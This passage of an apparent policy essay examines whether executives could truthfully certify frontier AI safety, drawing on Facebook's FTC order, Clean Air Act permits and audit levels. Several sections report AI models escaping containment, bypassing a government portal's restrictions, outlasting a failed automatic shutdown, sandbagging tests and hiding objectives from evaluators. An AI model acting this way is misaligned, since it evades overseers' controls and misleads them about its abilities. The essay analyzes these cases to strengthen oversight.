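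Each quarter, Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers certify that this program complies with the order "in all material respects". They also certify that the company knows of no material noncompliance except what it has corrected or disclosed to the FTC. The first statement has no such exception, and the order provides no alternative form, like New York's acknowledgment, for a quarter in which that statement isn't true. Once a year, they sign a similar certification about the entire order.

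The order says Zuckerberg is "entitled to rely" on four sources alone when he signs: his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the program, summaries of the quarterly privacy reviews, and any serious issues in reports about leaked data. The compliance officers must review the quarterly reports in more depth. This arrangement makes the duty manageable for the head of a company with billions of users, but it also gives him a ready defense. If the sub-certifications and summaries show no problems and he has no other information, he can sign without asking any questions. The order doesn't specify what the sub-certifications must cover, so the company could in principle collect vague ones that protect him without informing him.

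The FTC (2019) announced that a false certification would expose the signers to "individual civil and criminal penalties". Its order against Facebook sets no penalty for false certification. The order also doesn't require Zuckerberg to certify under penalty of perjury, although it requires that oath when the company merely notifies the FTC of a new contact person. A prosecutor would probably use the general law against false statements to federal agencies, and would have to prove that Zuckerberg knew the certification was false.

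Chopra (2019), one of the two commissioners who opposed the settlement, called the chief executive's certification "laudable, but limited". He objected that Zuckerberg would vouch only for completed procedures, while Facebook decided for itself how much privacy its users should have. He compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. He noted that Sarbanes-Oxley certificates are tied to a measurable benchmark, because officers vouch for accounts prepared under known standards.

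Chopra's criticism fits the quarterly certification better than the annual one. The annual certification covers the entire order, including firm rules such as a ban on using phone numbers provided for account security to target advertisements. An officer can be plainly wrong about whether the company obeyed that rule. But most of the privacy program has no such fixed standard, and neither does a frontier developer's safety framework.

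An outside assessor also examines the program every two years. According to Chopra, PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook under the earlier order when the violations occurred. The 2019 order therefore forbids the new assessor from relying primarily on management's statements. The assessor must identify the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding, so it can't treat Zuckerberg's signature as evidence that the program works.

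The first assessment, by the consulting firm Protiviti, covered the six months to April 2021 and found that the main elements of an effective program were in place but that "substantial additional work" was required. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, quotes a letter in which Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, called the order a "watershed moment" that had led to substantial investment. Protti is not a neutral source, since the holder of his post is one of the officers who must certify under the order. Facebook renamed itself Meta later in 2021, and Meta (2024) reports spending billions of dollars on the program. The order evidently made the company spend heavily on privacy. Besides certification, however, the order imposed a record penalty, a new board committee and an assessor, and the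 assessment does not separate their effects from that of certification.

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relies largely on Protiviti's findings to allege that the privacy program was ineffective. It also alleges that the company misled users. Some apps kept receiving the data of people who had not used them for 90 days, after Facebook had promised to end that access, and coding errors let children on the Messenger Kids app talk to people their parents had not approved.

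The Messenger Kids errors ended in 2019, the sharing with unused apps ended in 2020, and Protiviti's assessment period ended in April 2021. Zuckerberg's first certification wasn't due until November 2021, for the quarter from July to September, which was the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary. These dates don't support the conclusion that his certifications were false or useless. The public version of the FTC's accusation, which is heavily redacted, doesn't mention the certifications. By mid-November 2026, 21 quarterly and six annual certifications had fallen due, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish them.

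Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) denies that the company violated the order. In its formal response the next year, Meta argued that the order requires a program with listed parts, and that it had built all of them on time. It said that assessors were bound to find gaps in the first six months of a 20-year program, and that this was expected under the order. The FTC reads the assessors' findings as evidence that Meta never had the effective program it promised.

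This disagreement matters for any certification of a technical program. Suppose Zuckerberg had been required to certify compliance in July 2021, when the company sent Protiviti's report to the FTC. He could have read the report, accepted his lawyers' view of what the order required, and honestly certified compliance. The FTC would have considered the statement false, but nobody could have shown that he knew it was.

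The FTC's proposed remedy relied on the assessor rather than on more signatures. It would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Meta sued to stop the changes, and Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reports that an appeals court allowed its case to proceed. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court held that the privacy terms had in effect become part of a court order. Years after the accusation, the two sides are still disputing who should decide it. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes a later hearing at which Meta's lawyer argued that only the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

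### California's perjury clause for privacy

A year after Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047, California adopted one for data privacy with much less opposition. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed regulations in September 2025 that require many businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal information, and some to commission yearly cybersecurity audits. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026.

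A member of the company's executive management team, not necessarily the chief executive, must sign for the risk assessments. The signer must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with the assessment rules, know enough about the assessments to give accurate information, and have authority to submit that information. The signer attests that the company carried out the required assessments and declares under penalty of perjury that the information submitted is true and correct. An executive who meets similar criteria certifies that the company has completed its cybersecurity audit.

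The executive confirms that the work was done and that a short filing about it is accurate, both of which she can check. She doesn't have to swear that the risks are acceptable or that the company is secure. The agency or the attorney general can then demand the full assessment. The attestation's narrow scope explains why the clause was easier to accept than the one in SB 1047, where the officer would have sworn to compliance with duties such as providing "appropriate" safeguards. But it also means a company could assess a serious risk badly, decide to take it, and still file a truthful attestation.

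The regulations cover some uses of AI. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. It must also do so if it plans to use personal information to train a system for such decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions. A November 2024 draft also covered training AI that could generate deepfakes or operate as a large language model, but the agency removed those provisions in 2025 after businesses and Governor Newsom pressed for narrower rules.

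A frontier developer may therefore have to file an attestation if it processes sensitive information, such as the health problems people describe to a chatbot, or if it uses software to choose whom it hires. Training a general-purpose model doesn't by itself require one. The assessment concerns people's privacy, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Nobody knows yet how well the attestations work, because the first ones, for assessments done in 2026 and 2027, aren't due until April 1, 2028. The largest businesses must certify their first cybersecurity audits by the same date, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030.

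### The chief executive's signature on an aircraft

Blazer and Coglianese made their proposal for aircraft makers in 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. In The Regulatory Review, they note that under FAA rules only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had vouched for the aircraft's safety. Those employees could face charges for false reports, but prosecuting them would not change the incentives of top executives, who were under pressure to compete with Airbus. In a 2015 filing, Boeing had warned investors of "significant risks" in meeting performance and reliability standards for new aircraft, including the MAX. Its chief executive had to certify that filing under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the FAA required no comparable certification.

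They anticipate the objection that a chief executive lacks the time and expertise to review hundreds of technical tests. They reply that he can't check every entry in the accounts either, and that Boeing's chief executive had two degrees in aeronautical subjects and probably understood aircraft better than accounting. A chief executive also chooses the people who do the safety work and supervises the controls they work under. This is a good answer to the objection that the duty would be impossible, but it is less convincing as a claim that the signature would mean as much as it does on financial accounts. There, a chief executive can rely on settled accounting rules and an outside audit, which have no exact equivalent for new flight software.

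Their evidence that certification works is weaker than they suggest. They write that studies show Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement "has achieved its end of preventing fraud", and cite a 2006 survey in which 68 percent of auditors said the requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. The survey appears to be the interviews with 30 auditors described earlier, which recorded opinions and did not measure fraud.

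The aftermath at Boeing supports the concern about lower-level employees. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. That year the former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that, after the first crash, he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. The SEC brought that claim under securities law, and he had signed nothing for the FAA, the regulator responsible for passenger safety.

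A certification might have helped if it had been worded narrowly. A chief executive who signed that "the aircraft is safe" would have been giving an opinion he might well have believed. Having to sign that the company had told the FAA about every material change to the flight controls would have given him reason to ask the engineers and pilots for the same assurance in writing. Blazer and Coglianese don't specify the wording, so their proposal could lead to either version.

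Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2020 it passed a law that requires large aircraft makers to have safety management systems, and the FAA's rules for those systems require an "accountable executive" to sign the company's safety policy. But a policy is a promise about future conduct, and in the oath experiments, general promises of that kind had much less effect than specific statements about a particular report.

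### Air-pollution permits

The Clean Air Act has the longest record of the regimes here. Since Congress amended it in 1990, more than 10,000 large factories, refineries and power plants have needed operating permits, and each must certify its compliance at least once a year. A "responsible official" must sign the certification. In a corporation, this is the president, secretary, treasurer, a vice president in charge of a main part of the business, or the manager of a large enough plant.

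Two features of the certification would be useful elsewhere. First, the company must go through the permit condition by condition, state whether it complied with each, identify any deviations and explain how it knows. A power plant might report that it met its sulfur dioxide limit, and that it knows this from continuous readings by a monitor in the smokestack. A reader can tell this claim from one based on a single test in June. On a similar form for AI, the company would name the model version it used for each test, and it would be hard to leave out the three-week-old version in the earlier example.

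The wording also requires the signer to have checked. She certifies that the document is true, accurate and complete "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", which is stricter than the "based on my knowledge" of a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. A plant official who made no inquiry can't truthfully sign, even if the plant complied. A signer who knowingly makes a false material statement can go to prison for up to two years, or up to four after an earlier conviction.

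The certifications have helped outsiders enforce the law, because they are public and the Act lets citizens sue polluters. Environmental groups used ExxonMobil's reports of deviations in a long case over its complex in Baytown, Texas, and in 2021 a judge ordered the company to pay $14.25 million. The reports made the case possible, which gives other companies a reason not to report deviations. Similarly, reporting a control weakness made penalties more likely for companies that later restated their accounts.

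The accuracy of the certifications is less clear. In a 2005 review, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the annual certifications among the permit program's weak points because some lacked required information. The reviewers checked whether the forms were complete, which is easier than checking whether they were true.

The best test of accuracy comes from a related program, the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report how much of each toxic chemical they release. A senior official certifies that the information is true and complete and that the amounts are accurate, based on reasonable estimates. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Plants reported large reductions in emissions, but the monitors did not show similar declines.

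In many sets of natural measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitors' readings and the plants' reports for most chemicals followed a pattern of this kind. The plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, which regulators watched closely, did not, and this suggests that plants were not reporting those two accurately.

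An official's signature therefore didn't guarantee accurate figures, and the reports seem to have been least accurate where the truth would have hurt the company most. The officials may not have lied, since the program accepts estimates, and engineers who use the same rough formula at many plants can produce odd digit patterns without meaning to deceive anyone. The study also doesn't show whether unsigned reports would have been worse.

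Evidence on companies that report their own violations is more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied plants that had voluntarily disclosed violations to the EPA. Regulators inspected these plants less afterward, and the plants' compliance and environmental performance improved, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. These plants chose to come forward, and companies legally required to disclose violations might not be as well run. But the result suggests regulators can reward honest reporting without encouraging neglect, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not seem to have achieved.

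### Where there is evidence of results

Researchers have studied outcomes only for the pollution programs, and no study has compared plants whose officials had to sign with similar plants whose officials did not. New York's enforcement record shows that some companies certified falsely, but not how many others did or whether the rest became more secure. The evidence on Facebook is one early assessment and an unresolved accusation, both about the period before Zuckerberg had to certify. California's attestations have not begun, and the aviation proposal never became law.

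New York's regulator is in the best position to learn how well certification works. Each company must send it a yearly filing that either certifies compliance or acknowledges noncompliance, and must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The regulator could check whether companies that certify compliance suffer fewer break-ins than those that don't, although careful companies may also detect more of the break-ins they suffer. A better test would be to inspect a random sample of the companies that certified compliance and count how many had the safeguards their executives certified.

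## What could an AI executive truthfully certify?

Few facts about a frontier model's safety are as easy to check as whether a bank uses multifactor authentication, which a New York examiner can test by trying to log in. An AI executive might certify that the company followed a procedure, that its controls work, or that a model poses no unreasonable risk. SB 1047's statement of compliance would have covered all three, but the signer would have needed very different evidence for each.

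### Following a procedure

In the earlier example, the chief executive learned that her biological testing team had used a three-week-old version of the model. A more careful lawyer might have given her this sentence to sign: "Before release, the company ran every test its safety framework requires on the version it released."

The chief executive needs a list of the required tests and a log of which version each team tested and when. The log can be very reliable, because an engineer can compute a short code, called a hash, from the computer file that holds the trained model, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash logged for every test matches the hash of the released file, the teams tested the released version. The biological team's log would have shown a different hash, so the chief executive could have found the problem even if the team leader had kept quiet.

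The word "every" is harder, because her framework didn't specify whether tests of an older version count. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses translating a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. "Test for biological risks before release" might become a requirement that a named team run named tests after the last round of training and a manager file the results before launch. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether tests of older versions count months before anyone signs.

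The same paper sorts the evidence available to a reviewer into layers. To check this sentence, a reviewer could start with the published framework and the organization chart, then read the internal test reports, interview the testers, and finally examine the logs. The interviews are worth doing because employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, although others may censor themselves.

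A compliance review checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough, and the chief executive's certification has the same limit. But companies can produce the evidence for such a certification today. By 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had committed to outside compliance reviews, so they evidently thought their frameworks were specific enough for someone to check compliance.

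The executive should also date the statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company can change a model's filters, tools and standing instructions after release, so a finding that was accurate in March may be misleading by April.

### Showing that controls work

A sentence about controls might read: "If a model in training reaches the internet, the company's systems detect it and stop the model." Finance officers make similar statements about their controls, and auditors test them by sampling transactions. Suppose the billing clerk at the machine company skips the check for acceptance forms on 5 percent of sales. An auditor who examines 60 sales at random will find at least one skipped check about 95 percent of the time, because the chance that the sample contains none is 0.95^60, or roughly 5 percent. If all 60 are in order, the auditor has good reason to think the clerk skips fewer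 than 5 percent.

An AI company can test a shutdown system in the same way, by staging escapes and recording whether the system stops them. After 60 successful drills, the officer could be about 95 percent confident that the system fails less than 5 percent of the time, and after 299, that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Engineers could probably run 299 drills in a few weeks.

However, this calculation assumes that real escapes resemble the drills. A capable model may search for the one route nobody has tested, and then the system's average failure rate means very little. Companies therefore attack their own controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet and break through the boundaries around its research systems. (These details come from a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's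 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).) If the attacks fail, an officer can truthfully certify which models tried, how long they had, and that they didn't get out, but she can't yet certify that no model could.

### Vouching for the risk itself

SB 1047 would in effect have required an officer to certify that "the model poses no unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm." To support that claim, the officer would need an estimate of how likely the harm is, an agreed limit on how much risk is reasonable, and grounds to believe that the company's tests would have revealed a dangerous model.

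Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has proven that it can, but when a model fails to write one, a more skillful tester might still get it to.

The problem is most serious for hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues while concealing them from its developers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of a model's outward behavior can show that it has none. If a model hides its goal whenever it suspects it is being tested, it produces the same results as a model without a hidden goal. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would still pass the company's tests nine times out of ten. If a model without one always passes,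 a pass should reduce her estimate only to about 9 percent.

Seth and Sankarapu would also like evidence from inside the model. In experiments they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In a separate blind exercise, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team denied access to the data. But Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. A detector that catches lies in researchers' scenarios may also miss a kind of lie that those scenarios left out.

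The title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper overstates what some laws demand. SB 53, for example, doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, though they count it among the instruments whose claims outsiders can't verify. They acknowledge that a company may satisfy the letter of such a law with its own documents, and that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently.

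The best reply in defense of certification is that procedural claims can be checked whatever one thinks of the tests. For example, one can find out whether the biological team ran its tests on the released version by asking the people involved and checking dates and files. The answer would be the same even if the model had a hidden objective, though it may then be less reassuring.

Their argument is also partly about access, since outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's internals. A chief executive can order her staff to run any of these methods on any model the company owns, but she has no method that would justify the sentence. She could honestly sign it only as an opinion, and a prosecutor would then have to prove that she didn't hold that opinion. An email in which she told the board that the model frightened her might be enough to prove this.

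### What accountants have that AI evaluators lack

A chief financial officer certifies accounts prepared under rules shared by all listed American companies, and judges controls by a framework such as COSO's. Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, and some have more than one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act, says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An OpenAI officer who certified that a model stayed within the company's limits on catastrophic risk would have to specify which framework's limits they meant.

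Accountants also have a way to decide which errors matter. They measure errors in dollars, so they can add up several small ones and compare the total with profit. Safety faults have no common unit, so if one team tests an old version of a model and another leaves a filter off for a day, nobody can add the two. The FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion describe the size of a catastrophe but don't help an officer decide how much a missed test raises the chance of one. The accountants' other standard, whether a reasonable investor would care, is easier to adapt. A missed safety test could count as material if a reasonable person deciding on the release would have wanted to know about it.

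Financial records can be reconciled with records kept elsewhere. A company's cash should match its bank statement, and a sale should match the customer's payment. The closest equivalent in AI is computing records. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours on the data center's bill, but its own list of jobs accounts for only 6.9 million. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the 10^26 threshold in most US laws. That gap is too small to hide the training of a frontier model from scratch, but large enough to hide retraining an existing model to ignore its safety rules.

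So far, though, few outsiders can make this comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes accounting for computing power as technically challenging, and expects auditors in less intensive audits to take companies' figures on trust. Test results are even harder to check because, unlike with financial accounts, no bank or customer has separate records to compare them with. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers used poor prompts, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

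Financial audits are done by a large, licensed profession whose work the PCAOB inspects, while AI companies are checked by a handful of organizations that they admit voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, AI evaluation groups, consultancies, security firms and law firms as possible reviewers. For a more ambitious review, they suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with an evaluation group. Accountants know how to test whether people followed a procedure but may not recognize a badly designed biology test. Illinois has made audits compulsory, although few people have been trained to do them.

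Supporters of certification should worry most about one difference, which is that financial lies tend to come out. If customers never accept the six machines, the cash never arrives, and the company eventually has to correct its accounts. A skipped safety test leaves no missing cash, so the company may never learn what the test would have found unless someone runs it later or the model does visible harm.

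Even real incidents can stay hidden for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure policy is the closest equivalent to the rules on financial restatements. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and a group of company leaders settles disagreements about whether to publish it. A public company that finds a material error in its accounts must disclose it.

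### Ten clean years

An executive might answer that her company has never caused a catastrophe. Suppose its true chance of causing one is 1 percent a year, which most people would consider alarming. It would still have about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without one.

A clean decade therefore does little to distinguish a dangerous developer from a safer one. Suppose an official thinks a developer's yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of a clean decade is about 90.4 percent at the higher risk and 99.0 percent at the lower. After ten clean years, the official should lower the probability that the yearly risk is 1 percent from 50 percent to 90.4 / (90.4 + 99.0), or about 48 percent.

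A company would need 299 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from that record alone, that its yearly risk is below 1 percent. The calculation is the same as for the 299 shutdown drills, but engineers can repeat a drill several times a day. The oldest safety framework is a little over three years old. Pooling companies' records helps only to a limited extent, because five developers that each had a 1 percent yearly risk would still have about a 60 percent chance of all getting through a decade without a catastrophe.

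Near misses are much more informative because they happen more often. Suppose catastrophes begin only when a model escapes its containment, and one escape in 20 leads to a catastrophe. A developer with a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would have a 20 percent chance of an escape each year, and only about an 11 percent chance of ten years without one. For a developer with a 0.1 percent risk, those chances are 2 percent and about 82 percent. Ten years without an escape should reduce the official's estimate of the probability that the developer has the higher risk from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

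The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The calculation also works only if the company detects its escapes and admits them. An official would therefore learn far more from a certificate that the company has reported every escape it knows about than from a certificate that it has caused no catastrophe.

### How much an outsider could confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

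| Level | How the auditor works | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system from outside for weeks or a few months | No evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spends months reading internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
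| 3, high | Has access to everything for several years | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Monitors continuously, inspects without notice and tests the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

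When the paper came out in January 2026, evaluators had done a few audits at the first level. The researchers thought the second would be feasible by mid-2026. They were much less certain about the other two, which they thought might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Several of the researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

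None of the example conclusions in the table is that the model is safe. Even the most intrusive auditor, with unannounced inspections and hardware tests, would confirm only that the company had kept to agreed restrictions. A second-level auditor could check the chief executive's sentence about her tests, and a third-level auditor could follow a claim about controls over several years. An auditor checking a claim of "no unreasonable risk" would lack the same evidence that the officer lacks.

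The public may not notice the distinction. Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap", because many people believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud. A certificate signed by a chief executive could easily cause a similar misunderstanding about AI, particularly if the company advertised it.

Cost is a minor obstacle for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost much less than the average large American company spent on section 404 in its first year. Companies have more reason to worry about security. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access stored data belonging to the bank Capital One. A reviewer who can examine a frontier model closely may also be able to help someone steal it.

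### OpenAI's record in 2026

OpenAI had two serious escapes in 2026 and described both in enough detail for readers to work out whether the sample sentences would have been true there.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that this happened "despite existing controls". A certificate about tests on released models could still have been true that month, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. SB 1047 would not have required a first statement about that model either, since the company was still evaluating it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it portfolio blindness when an auditor examines a company's most visible product while a riskier system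 runs elsewhere.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as admitting that its safety rulebook was out of date. An officer who had certified compliance with that rulebook in June might have been telling the truth, but the certification would have been of little use.

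The certification's statement about controls would have been false on September 20. A research model working on a training task found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown didn't work and that the model ran for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

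Suppose an officer had certified on September 19 that the company's systems would detect and stop a model that reached the internet. She would have been correct that they would detect it, but not that they would stop it. Still, before signing, she would have had good reason to ask when anyone had last tested the automatic shutdown, and the answer might have been more useful than the certificate.

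OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. An officer could certify that pause with confidence, because the computing logs would show whether those jobs were running.

The company has since built a central shutdown system for its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", and also stops output if the system itself breaks down. This claim is close to ideal for a certificate because it includes a number and engineers can test it with drills. But the officer would have to copy the wording exactly, because the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model. On September 20 the alert alone took up to 15 minutes, so she could not truthfully certify that the company could stop an escaped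 model within 35 seconds of its escape.

*Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. An officer could check the list of models that reached either stage against the list of reviews, and certify that no review was missing. She would need to specify who did the reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, which is weaker than a promise that it always does.

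Some statements of judgment can be rewritten as statements of fact. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model, even during development. An officer can't show that the risks are sufficiently small, but she can certify when the company made its finding, which safeguards the advisory group recommended, and whether the company's leaders accepted or rejected the advice, and the minutes would prove it if she left out a rejection.

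OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organized, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous for AI. OpenAI doesn't claim that it can prove its models are safe. For now, an officer could certify that a safety case exists, that named people reviewed it, and that it lists their objections, but she would be unwise to certify that its conclusion is correct.

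Outsiders have begun to check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors will see some internal models and training processes. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

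The program seems to fall short of the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, at least on staff interviews, since auditors at that level question people across several departments. If an engineer wrote on Slack in early September that the automatic shutdown looked unreliable, the assessors would have no direct way to find the message, while Altman could ask for it the same afternoon.

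## What could go wrong, and how could the duty be written to prevent it?

### Officers who would rather not know

If the certificate covers only what the officer knows, she has a reason not to ask for information, even if she can ask for any message in the company. Every question she asks adds to what a prosecutor could later prove she knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise her to ask very few. Research on restatements suggests this advice would often be sound, since executives whose companies had reported weak controls before restating were more likely to lose their jobs.

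Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, but it is harder to prove than it sounds. Under the Supreme Court's test from a 2011 patent case, a person must believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who is just behind on her email probably doesn't meet either condition.

Legislators can address an officer's ignorance by making her certify what she asked as well as the answer. The Clean Air Act requires "reasonable inquiry", which leaves lawyers to argue about what is reasonable. An AI law could instead specify whom the officer must ask, about which tests, and by what date. She might still be ignorant, but she couldn't truthfully sign without having made those inquiries.

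The certifying officer also needs someone who can answer her questions about compliance. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), developers pay outsiders to test particular abilities and safeguards, but there is little evidence that anyone checks compliance with the safety framework as a whole. An internal audit team that reports to the board could check it. SB 53 already requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share their reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A certificate could require the officer to confirm that she has read those reports.

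### Who takes the blame

If a company can choose who signs, it may choose someone it considers expendable. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony after hackers stole data on about 57 million people. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, who was Uber's chief executive when the breach happened, although Sullivan had told him about it. The next year the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's security. It did not sue the chief executive.

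Sullivan was himself at fault, because he had arranged to pay the hackers and have them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Still, both cases suggest that blame for a technical failure tends to go no higher than the head of the technical department.

The law should name the chief executive as a signer. New York's cybersecurity rule, which requires two signers, is a better model than SB 1047. In an AI company, the head of safety could certify the test results, and the chief executive could certify that she had been told them and had provided the money and time to fix any problems. Team leaders who sign sub-certifications should be penalized only if they knowingly lie, and their signatures should not excuse a chief executive who ignored other warnings.

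### Would careful people take the job?

The people most worried about AI may also be the most reluctant to certify its safety, which could leave the post to someone less worried. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the fear is reasonable. Brown spent two years defending himself against a case that a judge mostly dismissed in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

A head of safety whose signature the company needs before a launch has more power than one who can only advise. But her refusal would have to be visible to outsiders, or the company could quietly replace her. When a listed company changes its auditor, securities law requires it to disclose any serious disagreements with the former auditor, who then writes a letter stating whether the company's account is right. An AI law could require the same when a certifying officer leaves or declines to sign.

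The law should also give a complete defense to an executive who made the required inquiries and then honestly believed the certification was true. SB 1047's disputed perjury clause did not include this defense.

### Insurance and indemnities

An officer who loses a case may pay nothing herself, for example if the penalty is a modest fine for carelessness. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs and fines if she acted in good faith, and lets it buy insurance for liabilities it could not cover itself. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final court ruling, so the insurer may pay for her lawyers until then and for a settlement.

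No one can insure a certifying executive against prison, dismissal or a ban from serving as an officer. The rule should let the company pay for her defense, because otherwise even fewer careful people would sign, but it should forbid the company to reimburse a penalty or a forfeited bonus. The SEC's settlements routinely bar executives from recovering civil penalties from an insurer, and the stock exchanges' 2023 rules forbid companies to compensate executives for incentive pay they must return.

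### Lawyers and the wording

Suppose a law lets each company draft its own certificate. The chief executive's lawyers start with this sentence: "The company ran every test its safety framework requires on the version it released." After three rounds of editing, it reads: "To my knowledge, and based on information provided by others, the company maintained processes reasonably designed to support completion, in all material respects, of applicable testing." Each qualification is defensible, but the sentence might still be true even if the company skipped the biological tests.

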